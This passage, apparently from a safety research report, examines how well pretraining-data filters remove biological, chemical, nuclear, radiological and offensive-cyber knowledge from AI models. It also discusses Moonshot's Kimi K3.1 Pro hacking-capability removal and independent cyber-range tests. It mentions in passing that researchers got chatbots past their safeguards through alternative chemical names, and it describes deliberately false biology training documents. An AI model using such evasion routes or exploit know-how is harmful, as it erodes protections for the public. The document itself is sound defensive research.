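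Unlearning in English afterwards would not reliably fix the problem. Skow and colleagues found that the unlearning method Li and colleagues published with WMDP removed all access to facts in the language used for unlearning, but on average only 64% of the access in other languages. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning carries over best between languages that share a script or family.

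A better solution is to filter each language directly. A developer could translate the labelled examples, train a classifier on a multilingual encoder, and have speakers of each language check its decisions. If nobody can check the filter in a language, the cautious choice is to leave out technical biology and chemistry text in that language, although that makes the model less useful to the people who speak it.

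### Images, scans and recordings

A text filter can't process diagrams or photographs, but a text-only model can't learn from them either. The exception is scanned pages that the developer converts to text, where conversion errors can garble blocklisted words so that the filter misses them. The risk is larger for models that train on images as well as text, because they can learn a fact from a picture and later state it in words.

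*Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) taught models facts only through the images they learned to generate. The models could answer some written questions about those facts, but they could show many associations in images that they couldn't put into words. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge, fine-tuned four models on questions about images, which raised their scores on text-only questions by 1.2 to 8.6 points. Training on text raised scores on image questions more, by 16 points on average.

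Larger models learn more from both images and text, but *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the rate of transfer between the two stayed nearly the same across model sizes. A larger model could still gain more knowledge it can express in text from unfiltered images, because it learns more from each image. These studies show that such transfer happens, but none used laboratory diagrams, so they don't measure how much weapons knowledge a model would gain this way. A developer can block some of it by deleting the figures from any paper that the filter removes, and by running text recognition on the remaining images so that the filter can check their text.

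Recordings usually enter a text corpus as transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues included rewritten lectures in their classifier's training examples, which should help it recognise transcripts. But those lectures are in clean prose, while speech-recognition software often mistranscribes technical terms. A transcript that misspells a virus's name might not match the blocklist, and so never reach the classifier. A transcript omits whatever the speaker showed on screen, though, so it probably teaches less laboratory technique than the video.

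### Code, data files and tables

Filters designed for prose depend heavily on vocabulary, and some hazardous files contain few words. A genome file may consist of one line naming the organism followed by thousands of letters. A blocklist that flags only files containing at least two listed terms could easily miss it. It's unclear how much a language model would learn from such a file, but the sequence would be very useful for training a DNA model. Attack code can also look like ordinary networking code if it has no comments.

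Developers sometimes exempt code from filtering. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss model, describes a toxic-language filter that skipped the code and mathematics data because the developers thought the narrow subjects of those collections made it unnecessary. But the code collection also contains GitHub discussions and notebooks, which mix code with explanations in ordinary English. A weapons filter with the same exemption would also miss those explanations.

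A classifier that splits long documents into chunks may miss a hazardous table if it scores the temperatures and concentrations separately from the heading that explains what they are for. Developers can reduce this risk by attaching the document's title and the table's caption to each chunk before scoring it. When developers plant known documents to measure the filter's recall, they should include tables, code and data files.

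### Text written by an unfiltered model

Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. A developer might ask a "teacher" model to rewrite web pages more clearly, write textbook chapters, or produce reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions. If the teacher was trained on unfiltered data, any of this text can reintroduce what the filter removed.

Filtering a teacher model's source documents prevents only some of the hazardous content in the text it generates. When the teacher writes a chapter from a short request, such as "explain how viruses adapt to new hosts", it uses information from its own training. Its reasoning trace might include a hazardous detail even if the final answer is harmless. When it rewrites a page, it may add an explanation that the original left out. The developer therefore needs to filter the teacher's output as well, including the reasoning,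 and can't rely on checking the requests.

Even a fairly small model can restate hazardous text, as Llama 3.1 8B did when it rewrote papers for the *Deep Ignorance* classifier. A developer who ran the same process on an unfiltered corpus would produce several new explanations of each hazardous technique, which could be more harmful than extra copies of the original text.

Filtering can still help when a model learns from a teacher. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which students of up to 500 million parameters learned from a teacher on filtered data, and the unwanted capability stayed suppressed. This is encouraging, but the students were small and the attackers fine-tuned them for at most 500 steps.

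### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also used synthetic documents to try to strengthen their filter. They reasoned that a model with false beliefs about dangerous biology might resist retraining better than one that simply lacked the knowledge. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous WMDP papers in two ways:

- The weak version had to look plausible to a non-expert. Claude kept basic biology intact but replaced advanced terms, numbers and names with wrong or invented ones. In the example it was given, the anthrax bacterium is "cone-shaped".
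- The strong version kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with garbled high-school cell biology. Its example calls the same bacterium a virus.

The team mixed these false documents into the annealing data of strongly filtered models. On multiple-choice questions, the models relearned the removed knowledge slightly more slowly when attacked with fine-tuning. On the other tests, the false documents didn't help, and they often raised the models' scores for hazardous knowledge.

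The team suggests two explanations. First, the documents were still full of biological language, which may have made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions. Second, Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors differed between papers and the models may never have formed a consistent false belief. The result surprised the team partly because an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had changed what a model believed.

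Both explanations are speculative. Claude may also have left in some true statements, especially in the weak version, where it was told to preserve anything below college level. The team released models trained on each version, so other researchers can investigate. A developer who adds synthetic documents about biology to a filtered corpus should test the model again afterwards, because even text designed to be wrong can raise its score.

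### Auditing the data sources

A developer can find many of these gaps before training by listing every data source, the stages that use it, its format and language, and the filters applied to it. The table does this for the main sources in the first four of Apertus's five pretraining stages. Apertus's filter was for toxic language, but the same gaps would matter in a weapons filter.

| Source | Stages | Format | Toxicity filter |
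|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Edu | 1–4 | English educational web pages | Exempt |
| FineWeb-HQ | 2–3 | English web pages | Applied |
| FineWeb-2-HQ | 1–4 | Web pages in 20 other languages | Applied in eight |
| FineWeb-2 | 1–4 | Web pages in about 1,790 more languages | None |
| StarCoderData | 1–4 | Code, GitHub discussions, notebooks | Exempt |
| FineMath, MegaMath | 1–4 | Mathematical web pages | Exempt |

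In a weapons filter, the most serious gap would be educational pages, which the Apertus developers did not filter because an earlier classifier had already selected them for quality. That makes sense when filtering insults, but educational pages contain much of a corpus's science. FineWeb-Edu, a set of such pages, accounts for 4.8 trillion of the 8.6 trillion tokens that Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed. The filter also covered only nine languages, including English, and left out Russian and Arabic.

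For a weapons filter, the list needs two more columns. One should record whether a person or a model wrote the text, and if a model, which one. The other should give the filter's measured recall for that format and language, or mark it as unmeasured. Arabic pages should not count as checked if the filter learned only from English examples.

The list should include data from every stage through post-training, even small datasets, since developers can add hazardous material at any stage. Moonshot, for example, added security data in mid-training and reinforcement learning. O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist over a set of 98,764 multiple-choice documents before fine-tuning their models on it to check that the models understood the test format.

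A searchable index helps a developer check the list against what the corpus contains. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues built and searched theirs with less than 0.1% of the compute used to train Apertus. A developer could search every source marked "exempt" or "none" for translated names of a few hazardous agents, and start filtering where those names appear most often.

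## Filtering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear content

Developers usually treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category, and Anthropic's pretraining filter covered all four. But the relevant text differs a lot between them. Sensitive biology appears mainly in research papers, while sensitive chemistry involves reactions and many substances that are also used in factories, farms and pharmacies. Governments classify nuclear weapon designs, so less of that information should be on the web. Radiological weapons use materials that hospitals and industry handle routinely. A filter that works on virology papers may catch little in the other three domains, and most public filtering experiments have measured only biology.

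### Biology

The main concern is dual-use virology, which shares most of its vocabulary with medicine and general microbiology. A treatment guideline for influenza, a textbook chapter on how the virus copies itself and a paper on how it adapts to new hosts may all name the same virus and proteins, but they would help a reader do different things. Text about rebuilding a virus or making it more transmissible belongs in the forget domain, while text about recognising, treating or preventing an infection belongs in the retain domain. Vaccine research, such as the review of vaccine vectors discussed earlier, is harder to place.

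Filtering has an advantage in biology because many of the sensitive facts are experimental results that even an expert could rarely work out from general principles, such as which mutation changed the way a virus spread. If a filter removes the original paper and the reviews that repeat the result, the model has little from which to reconstruct it.

But some of the knowledge that researchers test is less specialised. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, checked whether WMDP's correct answers shared any distinctive word with the specialist texts that accompany the benchmark. It found such a word for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, but many of the matches were coincidences. It concludes that a substantial fraction of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. A filter that recognises only specialist papers would therefore miss some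 of the tested knowledge in textbooks and general articles.

Much of the work also depends on skills that people learn by practice in the lab, such as keeping cells alive and noticing contamination. Most novices in the laboratory trial described earlier failed even with a model's help. Some of this skill is written down as troubleshooting advice, and Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models can supply part of it. A filter could reasonably remove advice on growing dangerous viruses, but it should keep general advice on cell culture, which cancer researchers and drug developers also need.

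In biology, a filter can realistically remove specialised findings and protocols, and much of the discussion around them, but not the basic molecular biology that an attacker would also need.

### Why ordinary biology questions come first

The harmless text that a biology filter removes by mistake comes mostly from neighbouring subjects, so a developer should test the model on those subjects before checking its general ability. A broad exam can hide a large loss in one subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if a model's score dropped 30 points only in virology, its average across subjects would fall by only about half a point.

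Unlearning experiments by Li and colleagues show that the damage can be much greater in one subject than in a related one. Their method lowered Zephyr's college biology score only from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. A larger model, Yi-34B, lost 6.3 points in college biology and 28.9 in virology. Filtering may do less harm than unlearning, but it also requires drawing a line between related subjects.

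A filtered model can therefore score well on college biology while doing very badly on virology. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because both overlap with WMDP. The choice makes sense, since a lower virology score might only mean that the filter had worked. But a good result on their biology test doesn't show how the models would do on those two subjects, which are the nearest to the filter's target.

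A developer could avoid this problem by writing virology questions that a family doctor or public-health nurse should be able to answer, such as how hepatitis B spreads or who should avoid a live vaccine. Specialists would first have to check that none of the questions depended on dual-use research. If the filtered model did worse on them, the developer would know that the filter had removed ordinary medical content.

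### Chemistry

Sensitive chemical text includes production routes, ways to obtain controlled ingredients, and methods of weaponizing toxic substances. Some of it appears in specialist histories and old technical reports, but much of the related chemistry is in patents, journals and reference works written for peaceful purposes.

Four harmless fields overlap with it especially closely:

- Toxicology explains how poisons injure the body. Doctors and emergency crews need this to choose an antidote.
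- Pesticide research covers compounds related to nerve agents, since some insecticides act on the same enzyme.
- Industrial safety documents describe toxic gases that factories use in bulk, including how they spread and what to do after a leak.
- Drug synthesis uses many of the same types of reaction, and often the same equipment.

Searching for substance names works badly under these conditions because it mostly finds common compounds, such as the glycerine and nitric acid that dominated the search by Altemir Mariñas and colleagues. A longer list might not help, since chemicals also have trade names, code names and several systematic names. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past chatbot safeguards by using alternative terms or asking about lesser-known chemical weapons, and a blocklist for training data would have the same weakness.

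A filter could instead judge a text by its purpose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies a rule based on the Chemical Weapons Convention to conversations. The rule flags toxic chemicals when the conversation links them to hostile use or gives practical guidance for an attack. It permits chemistry that is clearly for industrial, academic, medical or defensive purposes. A pretraining filter with this rule would keep toxicology and safety manuals. But it would also keep pesticide patents that are useful to an attacker, because a patent's purpose is legitimate whatever its reader intends.

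General knowledge of reactions is probably a bigger problem. Chemists learn types of reaction that apply to thousands of substances, and use them to plan routes to molecules that nobody has made. A model that is good at organic chemistry might likewise propose a route to a substance whose recipe the filter had removed. A topic filter is therefore likely to be less effective in chemistry than in biology, and to become even less effective as models get better at reasoning.

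The published evidence is consistent with this view but does not test it. For example, Li and colleagues were reluctant to apply unlearning to chemistry, and their benchmark shows why hazardous chemistry is hard to separate from general science. Of the 412 chemistry questions counted in the preprint, 130 test "general knowledge", which they define as fundamental science about the target materials and their properties, and only 78 concern synthesis. Some questions also deal with explosives, so the score does not purely measure knowledge about chemical weapons.

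A synthesis route that is plausible on paper is not yet a working procedure. Li and colleagues note that an attacker would have trouble buying ingredients from large suppliers, and that reactions needing careful temperature control or the exclusion of oxygen are much harder outside a well-stocked laboratory. Purification and safe handling also take practice. General chemistry gives a novice little help with these problems, and none with spreading the product or avoiding detection. Even if a filter left the model able to sketch the reactions, it could still withhold tested procedures and advice on production, delivery and evading suppliers' checks.

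Researchers could measure how much filtered information a model can reconstruct by testing it on a harmless substitute for chemical weapons. They might remove every document on how to make one family of dyes, train a model on the rest of the corpus, and have chemists grade the synthesis routes it proposes for those dyes. If the model did nearly as well as an unfiltered one, removing recipes for chemical weapons would probably achieve little. This experiment would be safe to publish in full, which is unusual in this field.

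### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons differ from the other three because the law restricts the information itself. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats certain information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never had access to government secrets. This is called the "born secret" doctrine. Other classified information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be.

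Classification keeps many of the most sensitive documents out of web crawls, but it can't stop people from combining public ones. Zhang and Henderson describe two examples in *AI "Born Secret"?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the US government classified his work. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb based on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction against publication.

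Both cases are awkward for a filter that scores documents one at a time, since each source may look harmless by itself.

However, a design is only a small part of what someone needs to build a nuclear weapon. They also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and which takes large industrial facilities to produce. Phillips drew the same conclusion from his project and argued for stronger safeguards on making and using plutonium. Public text therefore probably matters less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, where an attacker could in principle grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a small sample. It could matter more to a state or group that already had the nuclear material, though a state would also have its own scientists.

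Export controls cover a separate body of information. The main US rule, Part 810, governs unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, according to the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. Its scope includes uranium enrichment, spent fuel reprocessing and reactor development, as the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains. The rule excludes information that is already public, so it restricts little of what a developer collects from the open web.

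The rule is more relevant to private data. A developer that licenses engineering manuals from a reactor company, or trains on a customer's internal documents, could acquire controlled information that no web crawl contains. The Department of Energy also warns that an unpublished analysis of public information may fall under the rule. This warning resembles the government's argument in the *Progressive* case and suggests that developers should check synthetic text about nuclear technology as well as its sources.

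According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the US Department of War wants companies to train models on classified material, such as surveillance reports, in accredited data centres. A developer would have to keep those models' weights and outputs away from public models, because filtering public data would not contain what the classified models had learned.

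Harmless topics related to nuclear weapons include nuclear power, medicine, arms control, history and news. Anthropic's classifier for conversations misclassified some discussion of current events as weapons development, and a document filter could easily make the same mistake. Removing the underlying physics would be much less selective. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn three physics subjects. Its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its score on two mathematics subjects fell by only 1.1 points. So physics can be removed with little loss in mathematics, at least in a small model that knew little physics to begin with. But engineers and medical physicists would lose a useful tool, and an attacker would have to obtain nuclear material either way.

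A better target would be the small number of documents that give detailed weapon designs or unusually specific engineering advice on enrichment. Developers would need government help to recognise many of them. There may also be a legal reason to filter them, as Zhang and Henderson argue that an open-weight model could itself be "born secret" if people can retrieve restricted nuclear information from its weights. The developer of a closed model might avoid this problem by filtering the model's output. It is uncertain how a court would apply the doctrine to a model.

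### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It requires no enriched uranium or nuclear weapon design, so classification offers much less protection than it does for nuclear weapons. The relevant knowledge comes from fields such as cancer treatment, industrial inspection, radiation safety and emergency planning. Accident reports are particularly hard to filter because they describe how people mishandled radioactive sources in order to help others avoid the same mistakes.

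The hardest parts of a radiological attack are the physical tasks of obtaining a strong enough source and handling it without injury. Locks, inventories and licensing address these more directly than a filter can. A filter could remove explicit plans for spreading contamination or defeating the security around a source, but it would have to leave most radiation science in the data because hospitals need models that can explain shielding and dose limits correctly.

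Even so, the largest published comparison of the four domains found the clearest effect in this domain. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to write attack plans. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan with the search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The study counted an improvement as confirmed uplift only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the grading scale.

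| Domain | Model help rated expert-level | Experts' estimate of weapon delivery | Confirmed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The delivery figures are the lowest of several average estimates for plans written with the model's help. The nuclear exercise covered acquiring and moving material, so it provides little evidence about weapon design. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the experts could only guess at how well they would work.

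The chemical and radiological rows show that expert-level help doesn't always produce uplift. The experts rated the model's instruction almost the same in both domains, but only the radiological plans improved enough to pass the test. In chemistry, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but had no measurable effect on the science, so a filter aimed at chemical synthesis would have missed the help the model gave.

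Biology showed the least uplift, although it has received most of the filtering research. This isn't a reason to stop filtering biology, because the exercise counted any attack with at least 100 casualties as serious, while most biology filters are meant to prevent a pandemic that could kill millions. But the result suggests that developers shouldn't neglect radiological text just because radiological weapons are less destructive.

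Amazon, whose researchers led the study, responded with further safety training and updated content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model then fell below the threshold. The changes they describe do not include data filtering, though an open-weight developer would have more reason to consider it.

### How uneven the evidence is

In the best-known experiment on a CBRN filter, Chen and colleagues measured harmful knowledge with WMDP, which has no nuclear or radiological questions. Their "CBRN" score therefore can't show whether the filter removed any nuclear or radiological knowledge.

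The score doesn't separate biology from chemistry either. The public version of WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, so biology would account for about 76% of the score if Chen and colleagues weighted every question equally. The overall drop of 2.9 points could then have come from a drop of 3.8 points in biology and no change in chemistry. They also combined the two subjects in their test of harmless science, so readers can't tell whether filtering harmed one more than the other.

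Biology and chemistry scores are easy to report separately, as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does for four open models. Llama 4 Maverick, the strongest of them, scored 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry, while Code World Model, a model for programming, scored 78.1% and 64.6%. The questions differ, so the lower chemistry scores don't show that the models know less about chemical weapons than about biological ones. The chemistry test is also less precise, with margins of error between 4.2 and 4.6 points, about twice those for biology. If a filter lowered a chemistry score by 3 points, a simple comparison of two models could easily miss it.

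Other recent work has similar gaps. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a section on all four kinds of weapon, but describes multiple-choice knowledge tests only for biology and chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists chemistry as one of the WMDP benchmark's three parts but reports results only for biology and cybersecurity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does include a chemistry test, but warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make a weapon.

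Google tested its Gemma 3 models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with an internal set of multiple-choice questions, and tested chemistry separately. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the models' knowledge only as "low" and doesn't include the scores or questions, so outsiders can't use the test to evaluate a filter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is public, but its 151 scenarios test policy choices, such as whether to escalate a crisis, so a model could do well on all of them without knowing how a weapon works.

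For domains that lack tests, a government laboratory could test filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model on private questions and publish only the scores, much as Li and colleagues did with their sensitive biology questions. Chemistry tests need less secrecy but more questions, enough to detect a change of a few points. Until developers have such tests, they should report each domain separately and, for nuclear and radiological material, claim only that they tried to remove it.

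## Filtering offensive cybersecurity content

Cybersecurity is probably the hardest of these subjects to filter, because attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge and much of it is ordinary programming. Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both start with finding it, which means reading the code, working out which inputs an outsider controls, and looking for a case the programmer didn't foresee. A model without that skill would be of little use for software work.

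Suppose a C program copies a user's name into a 64-byte space in memory without checking the name's length. To spot the bug, a reader needs to know how C stores text and that a longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That is enough to write the fix, which may be a single line. An attacker must also choose the extra bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions, despite the protections of modern operating systems. A filter could target text about this last step, but the step relies on knowledge of debuggers, assembly language and memory layout, which people who build compilers and operating systems also need.

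Software also gives much quicker feedback than a biology laboratory. A coding agent, which writes and runs programs by itself, can run the target software, see where it crashes and try again within seconds, so it can replace some missing knowledge with trial and error. It can also improve during reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for completing tasks, without reading any documents about hacking.

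### Where a filter could draw the line

The benchmark *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits the work on a known flaw into three phases, which a filter could use as categories. Security analysis identifies the type of flaw and explains its cause. A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw, and an exploit uses it to achieve an attacker's goal, such as control of the machine. For one flaw in the web language PHP, a proof of concept makes PHP crash under a tool that detects memory errors, while a public exploit opens a remote command line on the server.

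A filter could keep the analysis and remove the exploits. Proofs of concept are harder to place, because software maintainers use them to confirm a bug and check the patch, but an attacker can build on them. The labels on public code don't help much, since repositories use "PoC" and "exploit" inconsistently, as *CyberDualEval* notes. The filter would have to judge what each program does. One reasonable division would be:

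| Material | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for real flaws | Ready to run or adapt | Testing one's own systems | Remove |
| Malware source code | Ready to run or adapt | Learning to detect malware | Remove |
| Solutions to hacking competitions | Worked lessons in exploitation | Training security staff | Remove those on exploitation |
| Proofs of concept | Starting point for an exploit | Confirming bugs and testing patches | Case by case |
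| Scripts that imitate known attacks | Examples of attackers' methods | Checking that alarms go off | Case by case |
| Security advisories and patches | Showing where old versions are weak | Fixing and updating software | Keep |
| Secure-coding guides | General background | Avoiding flaws in new code | Keep |
| Manuals for debuggers and operating systems | Needed for most exploits | Needed for most software | Keep |

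Filtering out even the material in the top rows has a drawback, since security staff use exploits and malware samples in their work. If the material in the lower rows stays in the data, a capable model still has much of what it needs to write an exploit itself.

Security text is easier to find than to separate into offensive and defensive material. *RedSage* (2026), which describes a model specialised in cybersecurity, used a small ModernBERT classifier to select security text from a web corpus. With some general text added and duplicates removed, the resulting dataset had about 52 million documents and 46.8 billion tokens. A developer could use the same kind of classifier to filter out security text, but that would remove the defensive material too. Offensive and defensive material are often in the same collections. *MiST* (2026), which describes training a model to be better at security,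 draws on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, D3FEND, its defensive counterpart, and Atomic Red Team, a set of scripts of the kind in the table's fifth row.

*Mark, Don't Erase* gives some evidence of how close the two kinds of text are. For biology, general text was enough to protect harmless knowledge during refusal training. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the field, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless security questions.

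The standard test, WMDP, also includes harmless questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of its cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. The paper's model initially scored 58%, and the paper calculated that removing all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else would lower the score to about 30%, not to the 25% expected from guessing. If the model knew all the harmless answers, the figure would be about 37%. A developer who filters until the score reaches 25% has therefore probably removed some basic computing knowledge.

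### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3 that it announced in October 2026. Kimi's launch post describes the new model as a version of K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training. Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training.

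According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. This is generous, because rewarding a model for solving security tasks trains it in security whatever the developer intended.

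Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal, using an internal test called xdev-bench-hard. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. According to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in a sandbox and retrieves a hidden string. It has up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

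| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved 81%. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. According to Antipov, Moonshot attributes the remaining gain to better programming, debugging and persistence on long tasks, which improve hacking even without direct training in it. Some of the gain could also come from security material that the removal missed.

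Retrying could make up much of the loss. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the scores would imply that the removal cut the chance of success on a single attempt from about 54% to 43%. The released model would need only five attempts to do better than the other version in three. This estimate is too simple because real tasks vary in difficulty, but someone running the model on their own machines can retry as often as their computing budget allows.

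Moonshot has not published the test, but it appears to be small. The scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks out of 21, the smallest total that could produce all four percentages. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. If there were 21, the removal changed the result by only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The experiment is also weak evidence about filtering a pretraining corpus. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so the removal left in place whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. A filter applied from the start might have had a larger effect. The comparison also combines the removal of documents with the removal of reinforcement-learning tasks, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the 9.5 points. If most of the difference came from removing the tasks, filtering text more carefully would achieve little.

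Moonshot says the model remained good at ordinary programming. The released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The removal clearly did not ruin the model's coding, but finding out whether it did some damage would require running the unfiltered version on the same test.

### Moonshot's defence

Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), is to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model bad at hacking. Maier reports that the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that capability should spread gradually, and that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get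 a security review.

On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released one scored below it. By that standard the removal worked, even though it lowered the score by less than ten points. The standard's weakness is that it sets no fixed limit. As closed models improve, it allows open models to become more dangerous too, provided they stay a few months behind.

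The argument about defenders has some merit, because some organisations can't send their code to an outside company and would need a model they can run themselves. But they mostly need a model to find flaws and write patches, whereas Moonshot's test gives the model a hint and measures whether it can finish an exploit. Moonshot could strengthen its case by testing how well both versions of the model find and patch flaws. Defenders would have reason to welcome a stricter filter if the removal weakened the model's ability to exploit flaws more than its ability to repair them. If it weakened both equally, the filter would be removing the protective knowledge that Moonshot wants to spread.

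### Independent tests

The weights came out in November, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on December 8. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Faisal (2026) describes the results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. On a small corporate network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version that started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the third network, which had no known weakness, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every completed run.

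Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful run cost about $42. The ranges had no active defenders, and the first two contained planted attack paths, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-run company. There were also too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models.

These results fit Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models. They also show that this lag provides little protection, since K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, within the four-to-seven-month gap AISI had estimated in July. The filtering did not visibly widen the gap, but AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison, so its tests can't measure the filtering's effect.

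AISI also did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot measured. An earlier test of K3 gives a reason to be careful with Moonshot's numbers. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint team from the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32% overall, mostly for partial progress, and never reached the final stage of running code of its choice. The most capable models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Yet K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which require running such code. Moonshot's test is therefore probably easier, or gives more help, and K3.1 Pro could score far below 81% on ExploitBench. Any well-equipped laboratory can now run that test because the weights are public.

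The same team had K3 attack a simulated network, where it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Removing exploit code seems unlikely to reduce this ability much, since it depends heavily on planning and persistence.

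### Other developers and controlled experiments

Maier calls Moonshot's comparison rare, and most of the detailed work on filtering weapons knowledge has not covered cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes a different kind of experiment. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve a hidden string, to see how dangerous a determined user could make the models. Even after this training and similar work in biology, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Moonshot's two scores are for its model without this kind of additional training.

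The closest controlled experiment on pretraining comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained models with and without text from four specialised subjects, which were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. In the 800-million-parameter models, cybersecurity made up about 40 million of 16 billion training tokens. The researchers measured how far through its training an unfiltered model had been when it predicted a subject as well as the filtered one did:

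compute ratio = training the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect, and a lower ratio means the filtered model learned less. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio fell for the removed subjects but stayed about the same for general text. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects.

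The filter was much less effective when half of the training data had no subject labels and so passed through unfiltered. The filtered model then learned nearly as much about the removed subjects as the unfiltered one, with a ratio of 0.85. An alternative method, which stores each subject in a removable part of the network, had a lower ratio, 0.60. These results matter for cybersecurity because its labels are so unreliable.

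Those results are averages over several subjects, and they probably overstate how well filtering would protect against hacking. The cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers, including some on ordinary networking and operating systems, and general code and web pages stayed in the training data. The researchers also measured how well a model predicts such papers, not whether it can carry out attacks. A model could be poor at predicting the next word of a cryptography paper and still write a working exploit. Roland and colleagues warn that when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

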